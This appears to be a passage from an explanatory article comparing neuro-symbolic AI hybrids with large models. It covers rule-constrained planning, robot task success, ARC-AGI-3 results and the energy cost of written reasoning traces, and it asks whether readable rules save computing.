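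For example, if the task is to put an apple in the fridge, a model that handles images and text first explores the house and records facts, such as "the apple is on the table" and "the fridge is closed". The software accepts an object's location only after seeing the object from several viewpoints or handling it. The model then writes a plan under a set of rules that limit what it can write. One rule might allow the apple to go into the fridge only if the fridge is open, so the software blocks the words for that action until the plan includes opening the door. A search program compares different ways of continuing the plan and looks for one that reaches the goal.

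With this help, a 4-billion-parameter model beat a 27-billion-parameter model that chose its actions directly, by 32 percentage points in one household and 63 in the other. The smaller model needs roughly a seventh of the computing per token. The hybrid also generated up to four times fewer tokens than models that reasoned at length before acting, and processed up to 5.6 times fewer images than models that acted directly. Albinhassan and colleagues counted tokens and did not measure energy, but generating fewer tokens with a model of the same size should use less energy.

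The saving depended on combining the rules with the search. In one household, each alone solved less than a third of the tasks, while together they solved over 95%. The saving also depended on the researchers supplying the rules, a formal description of what each action requires and changes. They took the goals from the test's own symbolic notes. Most of the remaining failures came from the exploration, because the rules could not correct for objects the model never saw, such as an apple.

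The benefit was smaller for robots that had to control their own movements. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a readable plan to a vision-language-action model. A fixed grammar splits an instruction into steps such as "pick", "place" and "close". The robot starts the next step only when a small network classifies the current one as finished. If the current step involves gripping, a rule about the gripper must also be met.

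| Success after five demonstrations per task | Model alone | With the readable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| The same tasks with changed lighting, wording or camera angle | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| Real robot arm | 40% | 60% |

The first difference could be due to chance, but the second is too consistent across 1,200 paired tests to be chance. Not all of the second difference comes from the plan, because the researchers also let their system practise and learn from its successes. These gains are far smaller than the jump from 34% to 95% at Tufts, but they were measured on a much broader set of tasks. Since the robot still runs the large model throughout, the plan can save energy only by helping the robot succeed more often or finish sooner.

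In other hybrids, the large model writes the rules itself. The third version of the ARC-AGI test consists of small games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan moves. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from about 13% to 95%. The score measures how few moves a player makes compared with a person, so the program saves moves, but it doesn't necessarily save computing. The model has to write, test and revise a program for every game, and the researchers reran the games that went badly with a stronger model or setting.

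### The energy cost of a written trace

At Tufts, Duggan and colleagues measured the energy two small models used while writing plans for the Towers of Hanoi. Their measurements give an idea of how much energy a written trace uses.

| Model | Time per plan | Energy per plan | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.83 s | 269 J | 147 W |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | 0.22 s | 28.8 J | 131 W |

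The two models drew similar power, so the difference in energy came almost entirely from how long they ran. At Qwen's power draw, a trace that took a minute to write would use nearly 9 kJ. The neuro-symbolic robot used a tenth of that to plan and complete a three-block puzzle.

GPT-5 took 63 seconds per plan. Its energy use is unknown because it runs on OpenAI's computers. Much of that time probably went into reasoning that OpenAI charges users for but doesn't show them.

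A reasoning model uses more energy to produce a readable trace, whereas advocates of explicit rules expect readability to save energy. Developers can't simply delete the trace to save energy, because the model needs it to solve hard problems.

Developers can, however, build models that reason without words. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports on BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway that works through the ARC-AGI puzzles using lists of numbers rather than text. According to Pathway, running BDH-CQ can cost as little as an eleventh of what one of OpenAI's leading models costs. This is the company's own comparison of prices, which can differ for reasons other than energy. But if it is even roughly right, developers have a strong financial reason to give up written reasoning, and operators would lose the only explanation that most language models offer.

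### Scope, structure and readability

The advantage of the Tufts robot per solved puzzle, about 27 times, is the product of three smaller ones.

| Source of the advantage | Neuro-symbolic robot | π0 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power while running | 19.4 W | 115.2 W | 5.9 |
| Time per attempt | 43 s | 69 s | 1.6 |
| Success rate | 95% | 34% | 2.8 |

The largest factor, lower power, comes mainly from narrow scope. Networks that only have to move a few blocks can be small enough to run without a GPU, while π0 also stores what it learned about language and other robots. Narrow scope probably also explains most of the eightyfold saving in training. The ARC-AGI networks show that an opaque system can save computing by being narrow too. Duggan and colleagues could have tested this explanation directly by measuring the energy use of a small opaque network trained only on the blocks.

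Built-in structure explains much of the rest. The robot's networks probably grip more reliably because they receive only the relevant blocks as input, and its planner handles a fourth block without new training. In the household tests, rules and search let a small model outperform a much larger one. AXIOM learns quickly because it doesn't have to discover objects. These results are consistent with the sample-size bound, which applies whether or not the restrictions are readable.

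Savings that come from readability itself are harder to find. If an engineer replaced every name in the robot's rules with a random code, so that "the small block is on the right platform" became "x17", nobody could follow the plan, but the planner would find the same moves using the same energy. Renaming the conditions in a Tsetlin machine or the variables in one of AlexNot's programs wouldn't change the energy or training data those systems need either. The comparison of Steerling-8B with models that used more computing doesn't isolate the effect of readability. Where researchers did isolate the effect of readable structure in language models, it increased the computing needed.

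Readable rules could still save data and energy indirectly, by letting people find and correct mistakes. If the pump's supplier noticed that its rules ignored the second delivery line, an engineer could add one line of text instead of collecting months of new recordings and retraining the model. None of these experiments measured such savings, because in all of them the rules ran without anyone having to read them.
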